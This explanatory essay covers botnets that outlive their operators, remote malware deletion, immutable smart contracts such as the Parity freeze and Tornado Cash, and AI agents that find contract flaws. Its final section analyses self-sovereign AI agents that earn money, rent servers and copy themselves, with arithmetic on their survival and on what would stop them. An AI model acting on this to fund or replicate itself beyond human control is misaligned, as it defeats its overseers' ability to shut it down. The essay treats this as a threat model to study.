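A *botnet* is a group of computers controlled by someone who has secretly infected them with the same program. That person is the *operator*, and each infected computer is a *bot*. Bots often receive commands by contacting a server at an address written into the program. If the operator gives up the address, its next holder may be able to control the bots, much as someone who registers an abandoned storage bucket's name can supply files to programs that still use it.

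Some botnets grow through a *worm*, a program that copies itself to other machines without commands from an operator (researchers now test AI models for the same ability). Defenders often respond to a botnet with a *sinkhole*, a server that replaces the operator's. The bots contact the sinkhole, which records their addresses and sends them no commands.

### Why infection outlasts command

A botnet's operator is its principal, even though the machines belong to other people. The bots are orphaned if the operator abandons them, and have escaped if a sinkhole cuts the operator off. They keep running in either case because the victims supply the computers, electricity and internet connections, and the program restarts whenever the computer does. A company may eventually question the bill for a forgotten server, but the owner of an infected computer rarely gets a similar reason to investigate.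 A worm can also keep infecting new machines without orders.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the fix. The worm was hard to remove because it switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked security websites.

Every day the Conficker bots tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses. The operators could reach the bots by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block all 250. Microsoft, domain registries and others formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses in advance and sent the bots to sinkholes. Small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the operators reach some of the bots and install a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass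 updates directly between bots. In April the operators used this version to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought for $50 to $100. The operators later abandoned the botnet.

This history comes from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), which analyzes the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. With the operators gone, the records mainly reflect how quickly people cleaned or replaced their machines.

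The records identify computers only by IP address. A German household's address typically changed every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week, while a Dutch household might keep its address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore used the average number of addresses per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows a fairer comparison between countries.

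In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

bots after *t* weeks = *H* × e^(−γ*t*)

Here *H* is the number at the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median rate across 62 countries was 0.009, which gives a yearly decline of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37%. The yearly decline was about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, a botnet takes about a year and a half to halve and almost ten years to lose 99% of its machines.

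The Working Group's January 2011 review put the number of infected computers at more than five million. Nearly a million were still infected six years after the outbreak. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. People with infected computers were apparently slower than average to replace them.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up the cleanup of infected computers. A centre typically collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers, who were supposed to tell their customers, and offered help through a website or call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no visible difference in how fast infections declined between countries with such centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and those without (p = 0.54).

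The test covered only a handful of countries with centres, so it could have missed a modest effect. Staff at the German centre said much of the country's work on Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. But most of the infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the centres were meant to reach. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth the expense.

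Asghari and colleagues consider that a mistake, because a computer that still has Conficker is probably open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat at the time, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when they compared the lists day by day, a method that reduces errors caused by computers changing addresses.

A country's level of technological development and its use of unlicensed software had more influence on how far the worm spread. Together they explained 78% of the variation in peak infections, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turned off automatic updates for fear of losing access. This is a good reason to send security updates to every machine, including those with unlicensed software.

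The latest public count appears to be from about 2015, when DomainTools, an internet security firm, reported more than 700,000 infected addresses. If that number had kept falling at the median rate, about 4,000 would remain in late 2026. Such a decline can stop, however, as it did in another botnet.

### Mozi

Mozi infects routers, video recorders and other connected devices. Its bots exchange settings and copies of the program directly with each other, so the botnet does not need a central server to spread. In late 2023, someone sent the bots a program that replaced Mozi and then did nothing. The sender may have been Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities.

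Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, monitored what remained of the botnet for ten months in 2025. They found an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study by another team. The daily count stayed fairly stable. Nobody seems to be maintaining the program, since no new versions of it or its settings appeared and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

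Half of the tracked Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours. Mozi therefore seems to survive by infecting devices about as fast as it loses them. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, possibly because people had connected old devices with known flaws. Conficker had no comparable supply of new victims, because newer versions of Windows were immune to it.

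A few long-lasting infections keep the network connected. Only 83 bots, or 0.02% of the total, stayed active throughout the period when the researchers collected the bots' contact lists, and 71% of the other bots listed at least one of them. Removing them could damage the network more than removing thousands of bots at random. Mozi's most common settings still direct bots to report to a web address that is offline but registered, and Mohammed and colleagues warn that its operators could revive it.

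### PlugX

Hackers have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, for more than 15 years. Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the US Justice Department says worked for the Chinese government, used a version that spreads through USB drives. This worm hides a drive's files in a folder and leaves a shortcut in their place. When someone opens the shortcut, PlugX shows the files as expected while copying itself to the computer, where it infects other drives that are later plugged in.

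In September 2023, researchers at the French security firm Sekoia found that one of the worm's command addresses no longer answered. They took it over for $7 and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that bots contacted them from more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries over the next six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 appeared on any one day. The daily figure is a better guide to the botnet's size because bots change addresses over time, which inflates the longer count, as it did for Conficker.

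PlugX cannot reliably check who is sending it commands. Its messages use an encryption key in two parts, one stored in the program and the other supplied by the server. Anyone who controlled the server's address and understood the program could have used the infected computers for a new attack.

Sekoia developed two ways to remove the worm:

- **The built-in command.** PlugX already contained an instruction to delete itself. A single reply from the server could trigger it, and the same reply worked on every computer. Infected USB drives stayed infected.
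- **A cleaning program.** Six replies could install and run a program that cleaned the computer and any infected drive plugged into it at the time. It also deleted files that PlugX had collected and rearranged the drive's folders, so Aimé and Meslay called it very intrusive.

Sekoia built a website through which each country's authorities could select networks under their jurisdiction and send the removal command, because it did not want to change computers around the world on its own authority. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on infections, 22 were interested in removal and ten carried it out, mostly with the built-in command. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses.

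France cleaned several thousand systems in the summer of 2024. In the United States, the FBI first tested whether the command worked without collecting content or disrupting the computers' normal functions. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and by January 2025 had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Even if the published totals don't overlap, the US figure and the campaign's 5,539 addresses add up to fewer than 10,000, and Sekoia had been seeing at least nine times that many addresses a day.

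Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Dividing 4,258 by that number would understate the share of infected computers that the FBI cleaned, because one computer can use many addresses. The command could not reach infected computers that were offline, and a USB drive that still carries the worm can reinfect a cleaned computer.

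### Abandoned backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a computer that lets a hacker return later. In January 2025, watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* described taking control of backdoors that hackers had left on websites and servers. Some of these contained a second backdoor, which reported to a web domain that had since expired. Anyone could register such a domain for about $20 and gain access to the machines.

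Researchers registered expired domains and logged the incoming requests. According to TechRadar's *Researchers hijack thousands of backdoors thanks to expired domains*, they found more than 4,000 backdoors, all of which now report to sinkholes. Like the PlugX worm, these backdoors still tried to contact addresses their operators no longer controlled. Because hackers had installed the backdoors, the machines' owners were unlikely to find and remove them.

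### Emotet and the operations of 2026

In 2021 the German federal police, the BKA, went further against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, by putting their own cleaning software on infected machines. According to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*, many experts thought this at least stretched the law but generally regard the operation as a success. Criminals had rebuilt Emotet by the end of that year, since cleaning the old machines did not stop them from infecting new ones.

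A large operation in August 2026 isolated the bots of Sality, a botnet active since 2003, without removing the malware from them. Sality had no central server that a sinkhole could replace. Each bot kept a list of "super peers", other infected machines that helped pass information along. The security firm CrowdStrike inserted false entries into these lists until the bots lost contact with one another (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Authorities in four countries also seized domains from which bots could have fetched new programs.

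Sality remains on the more than 15,000 computers that were connected to the botnet when it was dismantled. CrowdStrike wrote, "From the operator's perspective, infected machines simply disappear" (quoted in Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to alert the computers' owners. The operator is unidentified and at large.

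Kapko puts Sality's lifetime total at more than 11 million devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes the 11 million as IP addresses and reports a peak of up to one million machines. The lower figure is probably closer to the number of computers the operator could use at once.

In November 2026, US authorities used several methods against Gootloader, malware whose operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes removing the malware from over 100 servers, including hacked websites, and seizing US domains. The servers were a small share of the at least 25,000 computers Gootloader had infected since 2018, but criminals used them to infect others, so cleaning them also protected computers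 that were not yet infected. Shadowserver again worked with providers to notify other victims.

Police in four countries also targeted hacked websites in June, when they acted against SocGholish, malware that spreads through fake software updates. Security Point Break's blog post *SocGholish Takedown* (2026) puts the number of cleaned sites at 14,971.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Legal authority | Reach | Main failures |
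|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off commands | Court orders to seize domains, agreements with registries, or the purchase of an abandoned address | Every bot that seeks orders through that channel, in any country | The infection remains, and the operator may regain contact |
| Remove the program remotely | A warrant or police power in each country | Bots that connect from that country while the authority lasts | Offline machines and USB drives stay infected, and cleaned machines can catch the malware again |
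| Ask owners to act | Usually no special power, since providers can contact their own customers | Owners whom a provider can identify | Owners ignore the message, cannot follow it or become infected again |

Cutting off a botnet's commands is the quickest way to protect the most people, but defenders must maintain the sinkhole for as long as bots keep contacting it. If they forget to renew a domain, the next buyer may gain control of the bots. Asghari and colleagues recommend long-term funding for sinkholes, partly because internet providers need the sinkholes' records to find infected customers.

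Asking owners to clean their infected computers is slow, but owners can also install missing updates, check USB drives and replace old routers, which a deletion command cannot do. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings about Conficker and others were soon reinfected. Licensing rules also prevented the providers from supplying a cleaning tool themselves, so they had to send customers to various websites. Both providers still had relatively low peak infection rates, so notification may work better when a provider commits to it.

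Cutting off a bot is sometimes hard to distinguish from changing a stranger's computer. The PlugX sinkhole only received messages until somebody sent the deletion command. CrowdStrike left the Sality program in place but changed its contact lists, which were stored on the victims' machines.

### Changing a stranger's computer without consent

The FBI deleted PlugX from victims' computers without telling them first, so they could not refuse or ask whether the deletion might damage something they needed. Most did not know their computers were infected. The server that sent the deletion command could also have sent other commands, so owners had to trust the FBI to do only what the warrants allowed.

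Readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) argued over whether the deletion was justified. One thought that only an emergency with no other reasonable solution could justify such an intrusion, and that malware several years old was not an emergency. Another opposed disconnecting infected customers instead, because that would cut off every device in the house and leave the computer infected.

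The US government defends the deletion by citing the warrants and how little the command did. US law allows a judge to authorise such a deletion to prevent harm. The command was already part of PlugX, and the FBI had tested it for side effects. The bureau also arranged for internet providers to notify owners afterwards. It gave no advance warning because Chinese state hackers might have adjusted, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

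That reason for secrecy would be stronger if the operator still controlled the botnet. By the time of the first warrant, Sekoia held the address and had published its findings, and SecurityWeek had reported that the operators no longer had control. Sekoia's control also made the danger less urgent. But waiting for owners to act had left tens of thousands of computers infected for years. Each could spread the worm to other people's USB drives, which weakens an owner's right to refuse a repair.

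A warrant also gives authority only within one country. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, told heise online that it could not use the French method because it lacked emergency powers over cybercrime. heise online questioned this, since the BKA had installed its own software in the Emotet case, which was more intrusive than triggering PlugX's deletion command. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can have internet providers send cleaning commands, but only in narrow circumstances such as a threat to critical infrastructure. It chose to pass the data to providers so that they could warn customers, which heise online says leads to very low clean-up rates. The BSI described the number of people affected in Germany by January 2025 as very low.

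## Smart contracts that nobody can switch off

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its own code. It lasts because thousands of people deliberately run the computers that keep it available, unlike a botnet, which relies on computers that its victims supply unknowingly.

Most of the cases below are on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether. An author publishes a contract by sending its code to the network, which gives the contract a public address. Anyone can then *call* the contract, which means running one of its functions, and the contract does nothing between calls. The caller, who may be a person or an AI agent with its own wallet, pays a fee that depends on how much computation the function requires.

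Suppose Alice publishes a contract that lets customers deposit ether and withdraw it later. If she dies, the contract remains permanently available, because it doesn't depend on her paying a server bill or on a schedule that could break down. It stays idle until somebody calls it, which a thief can do as easily as a customer, and then it works exactly as before.

### Who can change a contract

Alice can change her contract later only if she built in a way to do so. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, a US ruling on sanctions, Judge Don Willett (2024) calls a contract mutable if a person or group can change it, and immutable if nobody can change or remove it. An author can make a mutable contract immutable but cannot undo this.

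Even a mutable contract normally keeps the same code at its address. According to Katten's *Smart Contracts Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, customers call a *proxy*, which forwards their requests to a second contract containing the rules. To change the rules, an administrator publishes a replacement for the second contract and uses a secret key to redirect the proxy to it. Morriss (2023) points out in *EIP-6913* that this lets authors improve a contract, or postpone decisions about it, without moving everyone to a new address.

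| Administrator key | Who can repair or stop the contract | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds it | The holder | The holder, or a thief who copies the key, changes the rules and takes the money |
| The holder has died or lost it | Nobody, although the code allows changes | Customers rely on an administrator who can no longer act |
| It never existed, or the author gave it up | Nobody | Any flaw in the code is permanent |

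If the code is public, customers can see whether a contract has an administrator key. They cannot see whether the holder still has it.

### The Parity wallet freeze

In July 2017 a thief took 153,037 ether, worth more than $30 million, from three wallets made with software from Parity Technologies, according to Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017). These were *multisig* wallets, contracts that can require several owners to approve a payment. Parity released corrected code on 20 July, but it still contained another flaw.

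Each wallet was a small contract that passed its requests to a shared library, a single contract containing the working code (OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded*). Haseeb Qureshi explains that sharing the library saved money, because publishing code on Ethereum costs ether and each new wallet could reuse the library's code. The wallets used the DELEGATECALL instruction, which runs the library's code on the wallet's own records. Each wallet therefore kept its own list of owners, and the library's own list was empty.

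The freeze happened in four steps:

1. The library had a set-up function that recorded the owners of a new wallet. It had no effect on a wallet that already had owners.
2. In November, a user known as devops199 called this function on the library itself. Its list was empty, so devops199 became its owner.
3. An owner could also call a function named "kill", which deleted the contract. devops199 called it.
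4. The wallets went on sending requests to the library's address, which no longer contained any code. Their owners still had their keys but could not move any money.

IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* reports that the freeze affected 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, then worth $162 million. It describes the deletion as an accident, while people seeking to recover the money call it an attack. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, a GitHub user had pointed out the flaw in August and recommended that Parity run the set-up function itself. Doing so would have filled the empty list and shut out devops199, but Parity did not.

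The library had an off switch that a stranger was able to use. Ethereum has since restricted the instruction that deleted the library, so the same accident cannot happen again. The restriction also prevents developers from deleting their own unsafe contracts that way.

### The recovery proposal

The wallets had the library's address written into their code, so their owners could not point them to a replacement. In 2018 *EIP-999*, one of the numbered proposals for changing Ethereum, called for restoring the library at its old address, with a correction so that nobody could claim or delete it again. This required a *hard fork*, a change that every computer on the network has to adopt. Computers that do not adopt it continue on a separate version of the blockchain.

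Opponents objected that many other people had lost ether through mistakes and would get nothing. Some feared that a company with so much at stake would have a reason to bribe developers or manipulate public opinion, even if Parity did neither. Others blamed Parity for not getting an outside audit of its revised code and argued that a rescue would reward carelessness.

An earlier proposal, EIP-867, would have created a standard process for all such recoveries. EIP-999's author pointed out that opponents of EIP-867 had said recoveries should be rare exceptions, while opponents of EIP-999 said everyone should be able to recover lost funds. Some participants opposed any recovery, whatever the procedure.

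EIP-999 lost a vote weighted by how much ether each voter held. The proposal's author had not endorsed the vote, and Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has no intention of splitting Ethereum over 513000 stranded ETH* reports doubts about its fairness. Parity said it would not split the blockchain to recover the money, and Ethereum never adopted the proposal.

The owners are still trying to recover their ether. A newer proposal, *EIP-XXXX* (the number is a placeholder), would restore any shared library that meets six conditions, including that an outsider destroyed it through a flaw. In the main version of its consent rule, the owners of at least half the frozen ether would have to agree, and those who objected would have to own less than a tenth of it. *EIP-XXXX* was written on behalf of affected owners and stresses that most of them had no connection with Parity. That may be true of the number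 of owners, but OpenZeppelin estimated early on that the Web3 Foundation, which backed a project that Parity was building, owned more than 300,000 of the frozen ether, well over half.

One reply suggested avoiding a fork by searching for a way to publish new code at the library's old address. Ethereum calculates each new contract's address from its inputs, so someone could in principle try inputs until one produced the right address. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible addresses, so a million processors each trying a billion inputs a second would need about 5 × 10²⁵ years on average.

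### The DAO fork

In 2016, two years before EIP-999, Ethereum rewrote its records to undo a theft. An attacker had used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, to take ether worth about $50 million. The ether was still in a known set of accounts, so the network could move it before the attacker spent it.

*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) records that at block 1,920,000, a point in the blockchain's sequence of records, the network transferred all the ether in a list of accounts to a new contract, where holders of the DAO's tokens could exchange them for ether. The fork changed only the balances, not the rules of Ethereum, and Detrio calls it an "irregular state change". According to *EIP-XXXX*, it moved 3.6 million ether, about seven times the amount in the Parity wallets. People who rejected the fork kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic.

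The DAO fork shows that enough people acting together can change an "immutable" contract, even though no individual can. It is hard to say who those people are. In the discussion of EIP-999, one participant argued that the final decision belongs to everyone who chooses which version of the software to run. Another replied that the developers' meetings decide which version counts as Ethereum, and that leaving for another version is a weak form of voting.

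Several differences may explain why the network rescued the DAO's investors but not Parity's customers. The DAO involved more ether, and without a fork a thief would have kept it. Nobody could spend the Parity ether, so leaving it frozen rewarded no one. By 2018 people had also seen a fork divide the community. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

A collective vote is a poor way to reclaim ordinary abandoned contracts, because it takes a loss large enough to get the whole network's attention, and even half a million ether was not enough. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal EIP-867 described proposals to recover frozen funds as "almost never successful", partly because each required a subjective judgement of its merits. A standard rule would make those judgements more consistent, but people would still have to agree to the rule.

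### Losses from old contracts

On 8 January 2026 an attacker took 8,535 ether, worth about $26 million, from a contract that Truebit, an Ethereum project, had published in 2021. The contract sold Truebit's token and bought it back. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* traces the loss to an *integer overflow*, in which a result too large for the space available wraps round to a small number. If the largest number a program can store is 255, adding 200 and 60 gives 4. The attacker ordered so many tokens that the calculated price fell to zero, then sold them back for ether.

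Newer versions of Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts, check for this error automatically, but Truebit's contract used an older version. DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols* found no public record of an outside audit. A second attacker soon took more than $200,000. According to Rekt's *Truebit*, the first attacker's wallet had taken 5 ether from another project twelve days earlier, which suggests the attacker was searching for weak contracts.

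Truebit's contract was old, but it still had a principal. The people responsible for it contacted the police after the theft. Balancer, a trading service that lost $128 million in November 2025, according to DL News, also still had a principal. Its contract had been in use since 2021 and had passed several audits. Attackers also hit contracts from 2020 and 2021 at Yearn Finance, Rari Capital and Ribbon Finance.

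Nobody has counted the old contracts that remain safe, so these cases do not prove that old contracts are riskier than new ones. An integer overflow also cost Cetus, an exchange on another blockchain, about $220 million in 2025. But DL News gives two good reasons for concern about old code. Developers wrote it before some flaws were widely known, and many old projects hold large sums but are not actively maintained. Some developers suspect that attackers now use AI to find such contracts.

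### AI agents that find flaws

AI agents can do this kind of work. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues used simulated blockchains to test ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models exploited 207 of the contracts, or 51%, and took a simulated $550 million.

The models might have read about some of these attacks during training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at attacks that took place after the models' training data ended. Three models between them succeeded on 19 of the contracts in this later group, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value.

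A further test used 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, with a combined value of $3,694. Searching all the contracts with one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The profit was tiny, but the models are now a year old, and Xiao and colleagues found that the computing needed for a successful attack was falling quickly. The results are best treated as a minimum for what attackers can do in late 2026.

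Low search costs matter most for small, forgotten contracts. GPT-5's search cost $1,738 for each flawed contract it found, so an attacker would break even if the average flaw yielded that much. If the cost fell by 90%, $174 would be enough. Contracts once too obscure for a skilled person to examine could then become worth attacking.

The risk also accumulates. If each new generation of AI models had a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in a particular contract that earlier models missed, the chance that at least one of ten generations would find a flaw is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2% is invented, because the search covered new contracts and gives no direct estimate for old ones. A contract that has held a large sum for years has also survived many attempts to rob it. But attackers can use new models to search an unmaintained contract for flaws, and it has no maintainers using the same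 models to find and repair them. Anyone with money in an unmaintained contract should withdraw it unless they have a strong reason to leave it there.

### Van Loon v. Treasury

Governments have also tried to stop people from using contracts that work as their authors intended. Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a set of contracts that hides where ether came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, in a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different account. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals. The developers could originally change the pools, but they gave up that control in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

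In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions covered at least 20 immutable contracts. Six users sued, including one who had donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would trace the payment to him.

The Treasury relied mainly on a 1977 law that allows the president to block property in which a foreign national has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, ruled that the immutable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. An owner can normally exclude others, but nobody can exclude anyone from the Tornado Cash pools.

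The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, both of which its regulations treat as property. The appeals court said that a contract in the legal sense needs at least two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with software. It also said that a service involves human effort, so it classed the pools as tools for providing one. A lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but the appeals court pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

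The sanctions had not stopped the pools from working, and the court noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. It accepted that its ruling left a gap in the government's powers but said only Congress could fill it. The ruling does not protect mutable contracts. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could be sanctioned, or discuss contracts whose administrator has lost the key.

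The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the list, and in its *Notice* (2025) it told the lower court that the case was now moot. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the department presented the removal as its own choice. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the users objected that the department could not avoid a judgment this way.

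The decision gives authors a reason to give up control of their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that making a contract upgradable may expose it to sanctions again, even though some legislation requires contracts used by DAOs to be upgradable. Authors who keep the power to fix flaws may therefore take on a legal risk that they could avoid by abandoning the contract.

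### The case for immutability

People who use an immutable contract do not have to trust an administrator. Nobody can change the rules after they deposit their money, and there is no administrator key for a thief to steal or a government to demand. If Alice runs a deposit contract that needs her approval for each withdrawal, her customers may lose all their money when she dies, but if the contract has no administrator, they can still withdraw it without finding her heirs or asking a court for help.

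Customers still have to trust the code, and few of them can check it. Immutability therefore suits a short, simple contract that many experts have examined. It is harder to defend for a complicated contract that holds a lot of other people's money, because a single mistake can expose all of it and nobody can fix the code.

### Pauses, delays and expiry

A pause function lets an administrator stop a contract quickly while somebody investigates. It helps only if someone is watching, and an attack can be over within a single transaction, as the attack on Truebit was. A pause can also do harm if the administrator stops withdrawals and then loses the key, because the customers' money is then frozen as permanently as Parity's was. A safer design ends each pause automatically after a few days, or lets the administrator block new deposits but never withdrawals.

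For larger changes, a contract can require a delay of, say, a week between the administrator announcing a new version and that version taking effect, so customers who object can withdraw first. The delay protects them from a dishonest administrator or a stolen key. But it slows urgent repairs, and announcing a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers. Allowing an immediate, temporary pause alongside delayed upgrades avoids much of this problem.

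Several people can share control of a contract so that control survives the loss of one key. Suppose any three of five keys can approve a change, and each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their key. The chance of losing at least three keys, and therefore control, is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The benefit is smaller if all five holders work for a company that closes.

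An expiry date works without an administrator. A contract runs only when someone calls it, so it cannot shut itself down at a set time. Its code can instead check the date at the start of each call and, after the deadline, refuse deposits but still allow withdrawals. This stops new money from entering an abandoned contract, although a flaw in the withdrawal code would still put the remaining money at risk. Developers have to include the check when they write the contract, so it cannot help immutable contracts that already exist.

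The network could make those contracts expire by charging rent for storage or by removing long-unused data. Rent would clear away empty contracts first, while the ones most attractive to thieves could keep paying from the money they hold. Removing unused data is risky because an inactive contract may hold somebody's savings. *EIP-XXXX* warns that an expiry scheme under discussion for Ethereum could remove the frozen Parity wallets before the community has decided whether to restore them. Letting owners recover expired data by proving what it contained would be less drastic, but it would also leave old flaws recoverable.

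### Rescue and blocking from outside

When nobody can repair a contract, a friendly hacker can sometimes use a flaw in it to take the money before a thief does, and then return it. This happened with one of the two new flaws that Xiao and colleagues report their models found. The developers did not reply to a warning, but an anonymous hacker recovered the money and gave it back to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the contract with the other flaw, and four days later an attacker took about $1,000.

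Rescuers need skill and luck, and the owners have to trust them to return the money. Rescuers also take other people's property without permission, which raises the same problem of consent as deleting malware from a stranger's computer. They can only retrieve money that a flaw allows someone to move, so they could do nothing for the owners of the Parity wallets.

The remaining option is to leave the contract running and have outside services block access to it, which Hu and Fangting compare to quarantine. Websites can stop offering the contract to visitors. Issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze tokens that pass through it. Oracles, which supply contracts with outside information such as prices, can refuse to serve it. Exchanges can turn away customers who want to convert its proceeds into dollars.

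Blocking works best against people who depend on these companies, including most ordinary users and many thieves who want to cash out. Someone with technical knowledge can still call the contract directly. Blocks can also affect innocent people, because anyone can send ether to an account without its owner's consent. The Fifth Circuit noted that sanctions could make some people liable for transfers from Tornado Cash that they never requested.

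## AI agents that pay for themselves or copy themselves

Unlike a smart contract, which does nothing until somebody calls it, an AI agent with its own wallet could look for work, rent the computers it runs on and start copies of itself, all after its principal is gone. Researchers have tested most of these abilities separately, but no known agent has combined them and lasted without human support.

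### What makes an agent self-sovereign

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources, and plans and acts online without needing people to take part. Three mechanisms would keep it running. First, it earns at least as much as it spends, for example from freelance work or trading, and keeps the money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires a secret key but no proof of identity. Second, it rents new machines and moves its code, memory and keys onto them, so closing one account does not shut it down. Third, it adapts its methods when a website changes its rules or a source of income ends. It tests each change before using it and reverses any that make its results worse.

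Qu and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent can change its methods but not the goal its developer gave it, such as earning steady revenue. Fixing the goal does little to prevent crime, because an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise revenue may find that spam or phishing earns more than honest work.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
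|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, while a person supplies accounts, computing and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Hold its own money and cover its costs | Closing the host or account it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its methods and code as conditions change | Action by several organisations, since no single one controls it |

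Alice's equipment agent is at level 1, even after she leaves, because her company still pays for it.

An agent at level 3 might copy only the program that connects its model to tools and memory, and pay a company for the use of the model. All its copies then depend on that company. To avoid this, the agent would need a copy of the model's *weights* (the billions of numbers that training produces) and a computer powerful enough to run them.

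### How long the money lasts

An agent that spends more than it earns has a predictable end:

days left = savings / (daily costs − daily income)

If an AI agent has $500, spends $12 a day and earns $7 a day, it lasts 500 / (12 − 7) = 100 days. If it earns $12 a day, it never runs out of money. Qu and colleagues set the threshold at the point where expected income covers the combined cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

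Breaking even on average is not enough if income varies, because a long run of bad days can use up the savings. Suppose the agent's daily income has a standard deviation of $20. Treating its balance as a random walk gives an approximate chance that it will ever run out:

chance = e^(−2 × average daily surplus × savings / 20²)

| Average daily income | Average daily surplus | Chance of ever running out |
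|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | $0 | 100% |
| $12.50 | $0.50 | 29% |
| $13.00 | $1.00 | 8% |
| $14.00 | $2.00 | 0.7% |

An agent that only breaks even is certain to run out of money eventually, although it has a 50% chance of lasting almost four years. A surplus of $2 a day makes it fairly safe, as long as its market does not change.

Covering costs appears possible but difficult. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that its maker, MiniMax, says can run for about a dollar an hour. At that price, a week of continuous use costs $168, which would leave $32 of the blog income for servers and other expenses. The two figures come from different systems, and the developer reported only one week's income.

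In a 2025 test of complete freelance projects, an advanced agent succeeded on only 2.5%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a higher success rate would not prove that they can make a profit, because other agents will have improved too and will compete for the same jobs. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects this competition to push pay for online gig work down to what agents need to keep running. That would leave agents near the top row of the table, where each one eventually runs out of money, although new ones could take its place.

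Copies also cost money. An agent with a surplus of $1 a day needs 500 days to save another $500 for a copy. To fund one every four days, it would have to earn $137 a day, more than 11 times its running costs. An agent that earns its money through honest, competitive work would therefore multiply slowly, while one that steals money or computing power could multiply much faster.

### Spore.fun and other agents with wallets

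Developers have built agents that partly fund themselves. Truth Terminal, an early example, was a chatbot that managed a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In Spore.fun, a 2024 project, agents produced successors and competed with one another.

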